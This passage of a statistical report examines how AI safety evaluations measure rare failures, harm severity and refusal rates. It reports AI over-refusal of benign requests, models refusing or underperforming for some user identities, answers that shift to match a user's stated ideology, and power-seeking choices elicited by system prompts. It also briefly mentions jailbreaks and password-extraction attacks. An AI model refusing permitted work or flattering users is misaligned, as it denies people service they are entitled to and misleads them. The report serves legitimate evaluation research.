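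A typical forecast was better than the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude suggests, since 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten. The others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell by about 0.7 as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts. Most of the probabilities were very small, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts would be for prompts that fail often.

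Jones and colleagues also forecast the other two measures. They tested whether different system prompts could lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions.

| Setting | Measure | Average error, line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, fixed sentence | Worst-prompt risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, one keyword in the sentence | Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
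| Misuse, fixed sentence | Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices | Worst-prompt risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices | Behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

All errors are in orders of magnitude. The errors for misaligned choices are very small partly because, on some questions, at least one system prompt in the test already produced the misaligned choice more than half the time. Without those questions, the errors were 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the log-normal fit.

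A fixed sentence is only one of many possible harmful answers. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average error for worst-prompt risk was only 0.17. This setting is more realistic but probably easier, because the researchers can't distinguish a *p* of one in a million from one in a billion with so few answers.

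### Errors from missing prompts and curved tails

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the same forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Here *p* is the probability that the model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, with 250 test prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, though they chose this example to show a large error.

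Their analysis traces the errors partly to chance variation in the ten highest scores, which adds noise and usually biases the forecast upward. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the average forecast for a deployment 100 times the size of the test is about right for one 460 times its size. This bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues found that forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. If the tail is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low.

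For safety, the most serious cause of error is a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test, which makes the forecast too low. In the invented example, suppose one prompt in 50,000 is in a language that safety training didn't cover, and the model fails on it 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including one. If it doesn't, the forecast for 100,000 prompts is still 10%, but a deployment of that size has an 86% chance of including at least one prompt with a *p* of 90%. Measuring *p* more precisely or fitting a better curve wouldn't help, because the test scores would be the same whether the model always failed on the missing prompts or never did.

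With real prompts, the forecast can be too low or too high. Schwarzer and Niekum ran simulations with another set of WildChat prompts and a similar score, keeping the deployment ten times as large as the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. A correction that works at one test size may therefore make the forecast worse at another.

So far, the test and the deployment have had the same distribution of prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't study shifts between the two, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures of overall difference and still have very different worst prompts. In a deployment of a million prompts, for instance, changing two barely affects the average, but those two could be by far the riskiest. In an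 experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks raised the squared forecast error from 3.1 to 13.8.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model so that the line predicts its worst failures better. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts. But the fine-tuning can also make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one password experiment without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

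### Forecasts without a fitted line

Angell and colleagues predicted the worst-prompt risk without assuming a shape for the tail. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of test prompts with a *p* of *τ* or less, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds *τ* is 1 − *F*(*τ*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This worked well when they used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the other 70%, but the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set. They also split the rewordings at random, so most of the 309 original requests probably had versions in both sets. The formula gives a risk of zero for any level that no test prompt exceeded, so it can't predict failures worse than those in the test.

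Other recent methods estimate *p* with less computation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the model under test but devote more computation to partial answers that look likely to become failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of prompts that make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources. Across twelve models, the estimates varied substantially with the assumed distribution of prompts, so a forecast for one group of users may be wrong for another. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic during deployment to include new kinds of prompts as users start to send them.

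## Severity lost when harm scores become pass or fail

The forecasts in the previous section estimate how likely a model is to fail, but not how bad the failure would be. Judges often grade severity, but a pass-or-fail threshold discards their grades.

### How the threshold can decide the ranking

In Example 2, model A fails often but mildly (a score of 1 on 10% of cases), while model B fails rarely but severely (a score of 4 on 2.5%). B looks safer with a threshold of 1, and A looks safer with any higher threshold. The evaluator can therefore make either model look safer by changing only the threshold.

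When scores are whole numbers, the failure rates at all the thresholds add up to the mean score, because an answer with a score of 4 counts as a failure at four thresholds. For A, the rates at thresholds 1 to 4 are 10%, 0%, 0% and 0%. For B, the rate is 2.5% at all four. Both sums are 0.1, and a published failure rate is only one term of the sum.

Failure rates from real grades can be just as sensitive to the threshold. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people grade 1,250 answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The graders rated 95 answers low severity, 39 medium and 7 high. The failure rate is 11.3% if all three grades count as failures, 3.7% if only medium and high do, and 0.6% if only high does. These rates don't describe ordinary use, since the researchers turned off content filters and used prompts written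 to cover every level of severity.

Readers can learn very little about the worst answers from the rate at the lowest threshold. If seven of the safe answers had been high-severity instead, the number of high-severity answers would have doubled, but the rate would have risen only from 11.3% to 11.8%. The new rate would still be well within the original rate's 95% confidence interval of 9.6% to 13.2%.

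Evaluators have practical reasons to use pass or fail anyway. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) combines six public tests, some of which have only yes-or-no results. It counts an answer as safe only if the judge put it in the highest safety category, which makes the tests comparable and the statistics simpler. The paper acknowledges that this loses information about severity.

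### What a severity score measures

One remedy is to report how often a model fails separately from how bad its failures are. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports the share of requests the model doesn't comply with, the average severity of its answers when it does comply, and the expected harm, which combines the two. In Example 2, the expected harm is 0.1 for both models, but the average severity is 1 for A's failures and 4 for B's.

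A severity score depends on what the evaluator chooses to measure. Hu and colleagues' scale measures how explicit an answer is, which can be quite different from how much damage it would do. In their data, a historical explanation of how thumbscrews crushed people's fingers counts as medium-severity violence, while detailed advice on using bondage equipment safely counts as high-severity sexual content.

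*SciHazard* (2026), a test of scientific risks, puts more weight on what someone could do with the answer. It rates the hazard of the request, *H*, from 1 to 5. It also rates from 1 to 4 how executable the answer is, *E*, and how much new risk it adds, *N*. The score is

$$H\cdot R\cdot\frac{E+N}{8}$$

where *R* is 0 if the model refuses and 1 otherwise. The vaguest answer to a request at the highest hazard level scores 5 × 2/8 = 1.25, while the most complete answer to one at the lowest level scores only 1. Someone who cares more about practical detail than about the subject could reasonably want the opposite order.

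A harm score also depends on which responses are counted as harmless. Most safety tests count refusals that way, but in medicine, doing nothing can injure a patient. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI medical advice on 1,100 tasks built from real consultations between doctors and specialists, and had specialists rate the possible actions. Depending on the AI system, the advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Always recommending no action would have had that potential in 37%. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, which a judge looking only for dangerous content would miss.

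### Failure rates and severity in OpenAI's safe-completions study

Training can change the severity of failures as well as their number. OpenAI trained earlier models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending mostly on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5 instead, which rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety policy. The reward for each answer is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0 and a borderline one gets partial credit, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would penalise both equally.

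The researchers compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which had the older refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new kind but also differed in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

One automated grader marked each answer as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. Another, which didn't see the policy, rated the harm as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how severe and how likely it was. The paper's short descriptions of these levels overlap. A catastrophic but extremely unlikely harm fits both "negligible" and "high", so the ratings for such cases depend heavily on the grader's judgement.

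GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. At equal failure rates, GPT-5 Thinking would have given about a third as many of these more harmful answers, and the actual reduction was larger because it also failed less often.

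In the controlled comparison, the new training improved safety on requests with unclear intent but made little difference on malicious ones. For malicious requests about illegal activity, the failure rate rose slightly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the additional failures were probably mild. Judged by failure rate alone, the model became slightly less safe on these requests, though it may have become less dangerous.

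The mix of failures can become milder without serious failures becoming less common. Suppose a model gives 10 serious and 10 mild unsafe answers before an update, and 10 serious and 30 mild ones after it. The serious share of unsafe answers falls from 50% to 25%, but the update hasn't prevented any serious harm. Reporting each severity level as a share of all answers, safe and unsafe, avoids this problem. Yuan and colleagues also charted those shares, and again found a shift from more severe to less severe harm.

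Human reviewers gave similar results. Without seeing OpenAI's policy, they rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity on a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). In the table, "unsafe" means a rating of 0 or 1, and "clearly unsafe" means a rating of 0.

| Comparison | Unsafe, refusal training | Unsafe, safe-completion training | Fall in unsafe answers | Fall in clearly unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
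| Controlled pair | 13% | 10% | 23% | 33% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 15% | 10% | 33% | 50% |

In both comparisons, the worst answers fell by a larger proportion than unsafe answers as a whole, so the failure rate alone understates the improvement.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Finance has two standard measures of the worst part of a distribution. Let *Z* be the harm score of a randomly chosen case and *F* its distribution function. The value at risk (VaR) at level *α* is simply the *α* quantile:

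$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min\{t: F(t)\ge\alpha\}$$

VaR doesn't depend on how bad the cases beyond its cutoff are. If model B's scores of 4 became 400, its VaR at level 0.95 would still be 0.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average score among the worst cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, showed that it equals the average of all the quantiles in the tail:

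$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

Harm scores usually come in steps, so the boundary of the tail can fall in the middle of a group of cases with the same score. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, give an equivalent formula that splits such a group. Writing *v* for VaR<sub>*α*</sub>(*Z*), it is

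$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\lambda v+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[Z\mid Z>v],\qquad \lambda=\frac{F(v)-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If no case scores above *v*, the CVaR is *v*. For the worst 5% of model A's cases, *v* is 1 and none score higher, so the CVaR is 1. For model B, *v* is 0 and *F*(0) is 0.975, so *λ* = 0.025/0.05 = 0.5. Half of B's worst 5% of cases score 4 and the other half are harmless, so the CVaR is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.

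| Tail | VaR, model A | VaR, model B | CVaR, model A | CVaR, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 5% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Worst 2.5% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

With a tail of 10% or more, CVaR is the same for both models, because the tail contains all the harm from both. With a smaller tail, B looks worse. The choice of tail size can therefore affect the comparison, much like the choice of a threshold. Spectral risk measures soften the cutoff by giving worse cases more weight.

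A common shortcut is to calculate CVaR as the average of all scores at or above the VaR. This works for continuous distributions but can be very inaccurate when scores are discrete. For B's worst 5%, the VaR is 0, so the shortcut averages every case and gives 0.1 instead of 2.

CVaR also needs graded scores. If the evaluator has reduced them to pass or fail, the CVaR of the worst 5% is the failure rate divided by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1, so it contains no more information than the failure rate.

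Another advantage of CVaR over VaR is that the CVaR of two combined risks is never more than the sum of their separate CVaRs. Suppose an assistant uses two tools, each of which independently causes a harm of 1 in 4% of sessions. Each tool has a VaR of 0 at level 0.95, but at least one of them causes harm in 7.8% of sessions, so the VaR of the total harm is 1. The assistant can therefore fail a test based on VaR even though each tool passes it. The CVaR is 0.8 for each tool and about 1.03 for the total, which is less than the sum of 1.6. However, Sarykalin and colleagues point out that VaR is statistically more stable, because CVaR depends on extreme cases that are hard to estimate.

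### Do the means in SHARP hide tail risk?

*SHARP*, a January 2026 study of eleven models and 901 socially sensitive prompts, uses conditional value at risk (CVaR) as its main measure. Abhishek and colleagues report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their results give little support for this.

The scores in the table are on a logarithmic scale of harm. The last column, 0.05 times the CVaR divided by the mean, is roughly the share of each mean that comes from the worst 5% of prompts.

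| Model | Mean | CVaR, worst 5% | Share of mean from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 | 35% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.90 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 | 23% |
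| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which rank next to each other, swap places between the two measures. Claude did better than Gemini on ordinary prompts but worse when each model was judged on its worst prompts. *SHARP* tests for this pattern, but the difference in the tail is small.

No two models in the table have similar means but a twofold difference in CVaR. Whenever one model's CVaR is at least twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as high. The paper also presents gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat as a case where looking at the tail would change the decision, but they rank seventh and eighth on both mean and CVaR.

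Abhishek and colleagues write that the models are much further apart in the tail than in their means. This is true in absolute terms, since the CVaRs span 6.7 units and the means 2.0. But the means separate the models more by ratio, since the worst model's mean is about 14 times the best model's, while its CVaR is about 5 times as high.

The rankings agree partly because the mean includes the tail. The worst 5% of prompts contribute more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's mean and about a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's. The paper suggests excluding any model whose CVaR exceeds a chosen limit. For these eleven models, a limit on the mean could exclude the same ones, unless the CVaR limit fell between 3.50 and 3.78. Example 2 shows that a mean can hide a severe tail, but the mean hid very little in this test.

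### How the scoring shapes SHARP's tail

Each CVaR in the table is the result of several scoring decisions:

1. Three judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, grade each answer without knowing which model wrote it. Their grades become scores from 0 to 1 for bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability, which concerns whether the answer is factually sound.
2. For each of these four dimensions, a formula combines the judges' scores *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>3</sub> into one score, *h*, giving more weight to the highest.
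3. A logarithm stretches the upper end of each combined score, and the four results add up to the cumulative log-risk, *L*.
4. The CVaR is the average of *L* over the worst 5% of prompts, about 46 of the 901. The paper uses the shortcut formula, but ties make almost no difference here.

The formulas in steps 2 and 3 are

$$h=0.2\,\log\!\left(\frac{e^{h_1/0.2}+e^{h_2/0.2}+e^{h_3/0.2}}{3}\right),\qquad L=\sum_{d=1}^{4}-\log\big(1-h_d+10^{-6}\big)$$

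where *d* runs over the four dimensions. If two judges give 0 and the third gives 1, the combined score is 0.78, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.33. After the logarithm, the answer contributes 1.53 instead of 0.41. This helps if the third judge has noticed a real problem that the others missed, but it also magnifies a false alarm.

Changing the constant from 0.2 to 0.15 or 0.25 didn't affect the ranking. Leaving out GPT-5.1 as a judge didn't either, but leaving out either of the other two judges reversed the order of three of the 55 pairs of models. Switching from CVaR to the mean reversed only one pair, as did changing the tail from the worst 5% to the worst 10% or 2.5%.

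The logarithm magnifies differences near the top of the scale. A score of 0.5 in one dimension adds 0.69 to *L*, while 0.9 adds 2.3 and 0.99 adds 4.6. A score of exactly 1 adds 13.8, a limit set only by the constant 10<sup>−6</sup>. If one of the 46 tail prompts went from 0.99 to 1 in one dimension, the model's CVaR would rise by 0.20, which is most of the 0.28 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a constant of 0.001, it would rise by only 0.05. The paper's robustness checks don't vary this constant.

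The researchers chose the logarithm because the scores bunch together without it. They also combined the four dimensions into a score between 0 and 1, whose CVaR is 0.962 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.965 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the apparent gap therefore comes from the logarithm, but Gemini 1.5 Pro has the lower CVaR with or without it. Gemini 1.5 Pro also has the lower CVaR when the score is the highest of the four dimensions.

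Adding up the dimensions can count the same flaw several times. A stereotype in an answer might raise its scores for bias, fairness and ethics. Scores of 0.3 in all four dimensions give the same *L* as a single score of 0.76. The dimensions are strongly correlated across all prompts, but Abhishek and colleagues defend the sum by noting that the correlations are much weaker among the worst 5%. This is weak evidence that the dimensions are independent, because selecting prompts for a high total tends to reduce the correlation between its parts.

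CVaR is hard to interpret here because the scores only rank harm, while an average also depends on the distances between them. If the severe score in Example 2 were 1.5 instead of 4, it would still rank above the mild score of 1, but B's CVaR for the worst 5% would fall from 2 to 0.75, and A would look worse than B. Failure rates and quantiles don't have this problem as long as the thresholds move with the scores.

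*SHARP* also doesn't measure whether a model treats groups of people equally across many answers, because it judges fairness within each answer. The prompts are mostly in English and reflect Western contexts, and each model answered them only once, with no follow-up conversation. Refusals and evasive answers can lower the scores, so a model may have a low CVaR partly because it was less willing to answer.

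## Request types and user groups mixed in one refusal rate

A refusal rate counts both correct and mistaken refusals, and it depends on the mix of requests as well as on the model. When two groups of users send different mixes of requests, they can have the same refusal rate even though the model treats them very differently, or different rates even though it treats them the same.

### Equal rates from unequal treatment

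Suppose two groups each send a model 1,000 requests, of which 900 are harmless and 100 are harmful.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 18 of 900 (2%) | 54 of 900 (6%) |
| Harmful requests refused | 80 of 100 (80%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |
| All requests refused | 98 of 1,000 (9.8%) | 98 of 1,000 (9.8%) |

The two groups have identical refusal rates, so the impact ratio, which compares their rates of favourable outcomes, would be a perfect 1. Yet honest users in group 2 get worse service, because the model refuses three times as many harmless requests from their group as from group 1. The model also helps with 56 harmful requests from group 2, compared with 20 from group 1.

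The differences cancel because harmless requests are nine times as common as harmful ones. Refusing 4 percentage points more of the harmless requests therefore offsets refusing 36 points fewer of the harmful ones.

### Unequal rates from equal treatment

Suppose a company offers one model in a homework app, where 10% of requests are harmful, and on an open chat site, where 30% are. In both places the model refuses 2% of harmless requests and 80% of harmful ones. Its overall refusal rate is 9.8% in the app and 25.4% on the site. Someone who saw only these overall rates might think the model was much stricter with users of the site.

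If the company makes the model stricter in the app, the pooled rates can point in the wrong direction.

| | Homework app | Chat site |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that are harmful | 10% | 30% |
| Harmless requests refused | 4% | 2% |
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 80% |
| Pooled refusal rate | 12.6% | 25.4% |
| Refusal rate if 20% of requests were harmful | 21.2% | 17.6% |

The model now refuses both types of request more often in the app, but its pooled refusal rate there is only half as high. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every category reverses when the categories are combined.

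The last row removes the paradox by giving both groups the same mix. Write *r*<sub>*g*</sub>(*t*) for the share of group *g*'s requests of type *t* that the model refuses, and *w*<sub>*g*</sub>(*t*) for the share of the group's requests that are of that type. The pooled rate and the reweighted rate are

$$R_g=\sum_t w_g(t)\,r_g(t),\qquad \tilde R_g=\sum_t w(t)\,r_g(t)$$

where *w*(*t*) is a common mix that the evaluator applies to every group.

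Reweighting gives a clear answer here because the model is stricter in the app on both types of request. It gives no clear answer in the first example, where the model is stricter with group 2 on harmless requests and more lenient on harmful ones. The refusal rates would be 3.6% for group 1 and 6.8% for group 2 if 2% of requests were harmful, but 25.4% and 17.4% if 30% were. The evaluator's choice of mix determines which group seems to face more refusals, so the only safe course is to publish separate rates for harmless and harmful requests.

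Reweighting also corrects only for the request types that the evaluator distinguishes. Toxicologists, for instance, send many harmless requests that look dangerous. A model whose refusals depended only on a request's content could still refuse a larger share of their harmless requests than of other people's.

### Refusing often and refusing the right requests

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested whether models refuse more as biological risk rises. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. All three prompts in a set ask for the same task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, but the targets differ in risk:

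- The benign target is a human protein with no biosecurity flag.
- The borderline target comes from a dangerous pathogen, such as the tuberculosis bacterium.
- The dual-use target is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly controlled organisms.

In May 2026 the researchers sent each prompt five times to 19 models, 18 of which they classed as frontier models. A panel of judge models sorted the answers. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

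| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |

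Youden's J comes from medical testing, where it is the share of real cases that a test catches minus the share of healthy people it flags by mistake. Here it is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones scores 1. In the opening example, J is 0.78 for group 1 and 0.38 for group 2. J doesn't depend on the mix of requests, because each refusal rate is calculated within one type of request.

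Grok 4.20 had the highest J but the seventh-highest refusal rate. All six models with higher refusal rates refused more than 30% of the benign prompts, which raises the refusal rate and lowers J. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate was 16 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6's. About nine tenths of the increase came from benign prompts, and Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the higher overall rate is misleading as a sign of better safety. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues think filters around the models may explain many of them. The results therefore describe the service a customer gets, which may behave differently from the model alone.

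J treats wrongly refusing a benign prompt and wrongly answering a dual-use prompt as equally bad. Opus 4.6 answered none of the dual-use prompts, while Grok answered or partly answered about 18%. With equal numbers of both prompt types, anyone who thinks wrongly answering a dual-use prompt is more than about 1.7 times as bad as wrongly refusing a benign one should prefer Opus 4.6.

It also isn't clear that a model should refuse the dual-use prompts, since many could come from someone developing a treatment. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote another 15 prompts that ask for something clearly harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these, and its J rises from 0.13 to 0.92 when they are used instead of the dual-use prompts. Grok ranks first with either set, but many other models' scores depend heavily on which requests count as dangerous.

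### Partial answers

A yes-or-no refusal rate also counts a vague, heavily hedged answer the same as a complete one. On dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 had similar refusal rates, 17% and 14%. But Gemini gave full answers to 16% of the prompts and partial answers to 64%, while MiniMax gave full answers to 65% and partial answers to 19%.

Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly answered at least 10%. Weidener and colleagues didn't assess how useful these partial answers would be to someone planning harm. Some might contain most of a working protocol and others only harmless background. Counting them all as refusals would hide any near-complete protocols, while counting them all as full answers would overstate the risk from the harmless ones.

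### Two error rates in 21 open models

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured over-refusal separately from harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that a model answers unsafely. They tested 21 open-weight models on four public sets of English prompts and used a language model to judge the answers.

If models differed only in how cautious they were, those with more over-refusal would have less harmful compliance. Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two (−0.03). These are some of the results on OR-Bench, a set made up mostly of harmless prompts that sound dangerous:

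| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so a high refusal rate does not guarantee safety. Comparing Llama with DeepSeek is harder because each did much better than the other on one measure.

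Adding up the errors would not settle that comparison, because the total depends on the share of toxic prompts, and only 655 of the 81,014 prompts in OR-Bench are toxic. Over the whole set, DeepSeek makes errors on 0.5% of prompts and Llama on 11%. If half of the prompts were toxic, the rates would be 15% for DeepSeek and 5.7% for Llama. DeepSeek has the lower rate when fewer than about 27% of prompts are toxic. That threshold doesn't show which model is safer, because it gives a needless refusal the same weight as an unsafe answer.

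### Groups mentioned in the prompts

Hasan and Biswas also compared prompts about different groups of people using ToxiGen, which contains about 251,000 statements about 13 groups. This comparison sorts prompts by the people they mention, who may not be the people sending them.

The researchers reweighted each group's refusal rate to the same mix of toxic and benign prompts, using the formula above. They then subtracted the reweighted rate from the observed one. With two types of prompt, the difference is

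$$R_g-\tilde R_g=\big(w_g(\text{toxic})-w(\text{toxic})\big)\,\big(r_g(\text{toxic})-r_g(\text{benign})\big)$$

This value measures only how far a group's prompt mix has shifted its refusal rate, so it is zero whenever the group's share of toxic prompts matches the common mix, however harshly the model treats the group. The paper's appendix nevertheless describes a positive value as over-protection. The shifts were small. For Llama-3-8B, they ranged from −0.96 percentage points for prompts about women to 1.16 for prompts about physical disability.

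Separate error rates reveal differences in treatment between groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of ToxiGen's benign prompts overall but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. In one example, the older Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

Hasan and Biswas give weak evidence for their conclusion that models protect people with disabilities less well than prominent racial and religious groups. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group and about twice its overall rate of 4.2%. But no other model clearly did worst on a disability group. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate on prompts about mental disability (0.05%) and its highest on prompts about Jewish people (0.59%).

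Most of the other differences in harmful compliance are too small to interpret with confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates for all 13 groups lie between 0.04% and 0.20%. The first judge model put Llama's overall rate at 0.11% and a second put it at 1.12%, so the choice of judge affects the measured rate much more than the user group does.

### Changing only what the model knows about the user

Real groups of users send different requests, so any comparison of their refusal rates has to correct for the mix of requests. An experiment can avoid the problem by sending the same prompts each time and changing only the user's identity.

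*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) compared how often ChatGPT refused requests after being told which American football team the user supported. ChatGPT refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans, by 5% on requests for censored information and 10% on left-leaning political requests. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) used short user biographies and found that models gave worse answers to users described as having less education or weaker English. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users.

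In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared stated identity with dialect. They asked two open models for one-sentence responses to 2,219 prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. In three versions, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In the other three, the user gave no biography and wrote the instruction in standard American English, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

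Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B failed to complete the task 1,743 times, and the paper counts all of these as refusals. Only 38 were explicit, and the other 1,705 were "soft" refusals, such as asking for the full prompt.

| What the user wrote | Soft refusals, out of about 2,200 |
|---|---|
| "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive" | 630 |
| Same biography, White or Singaporean | 848 for the two together |
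| No biography, AAVE | 116 |
| No biography, standard English | 95 |
| No biography, Singlish | 16 |

The cleanest comparison is between stated identities, because those prompts differ by one word. After adjusting for prompt and topic, Haq and Saldías estimate that saying "Black" instead of "White" raised the chance of refusal by 7.5 percentage points.

They also argue that dialect works as a jailbreak, since Gemma refused AAVE users far less often than users who said they were Black. But the AAVE prompts contained no biography, and standard English prompts without one were refused slightly less often than the AAVE prompts. Most of the apparent AAVE effect therefore seems to come from leaving out the biography. Singlish prompts did get fewer refusals than standard English ones.

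The soft refusals also probably had little to do with safety, because the prompts were the opening words of Wikipedia sentences and a model might reasonably ask for the rest. Which group seems worst off depends on how a refusal is defined. The stated White identity had the most explicit refusals, 15 of the 38, but the stated Black identity had by far the most soft ones.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, found that the choice of model and task can affect refusals more than identity does. They told 16 open models to adopt one of 15 personas, such as a Black person or a Muslim, and then do harmless classification tasks. Assigning a persona differs from telling the model who the user is, but it raises the same question about sensitivity to identity. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, the models refused 14.7% of the time on average.

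A few cases dominate that average too. Two Llama 2 models, which refused 77% and 87% of the time, account for about 70% of it. The newest Llama and Qwen models in the study almost never refused, though the refusal rate rose from 0.2% in Gemma-7B to 13.2% in Gemma2-9B. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated the effect of personas.

A model that answers every user may still give different users different answers. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) combined political questions with 2,700 user biographies that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. The models' answers became more liberal when the biography said the user was liberal, and more conservative when it said the user was conservative. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than any other attribute. A refusal rate would not show these shifts,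 because both answers count as compliance.

### The same prompts in different languages

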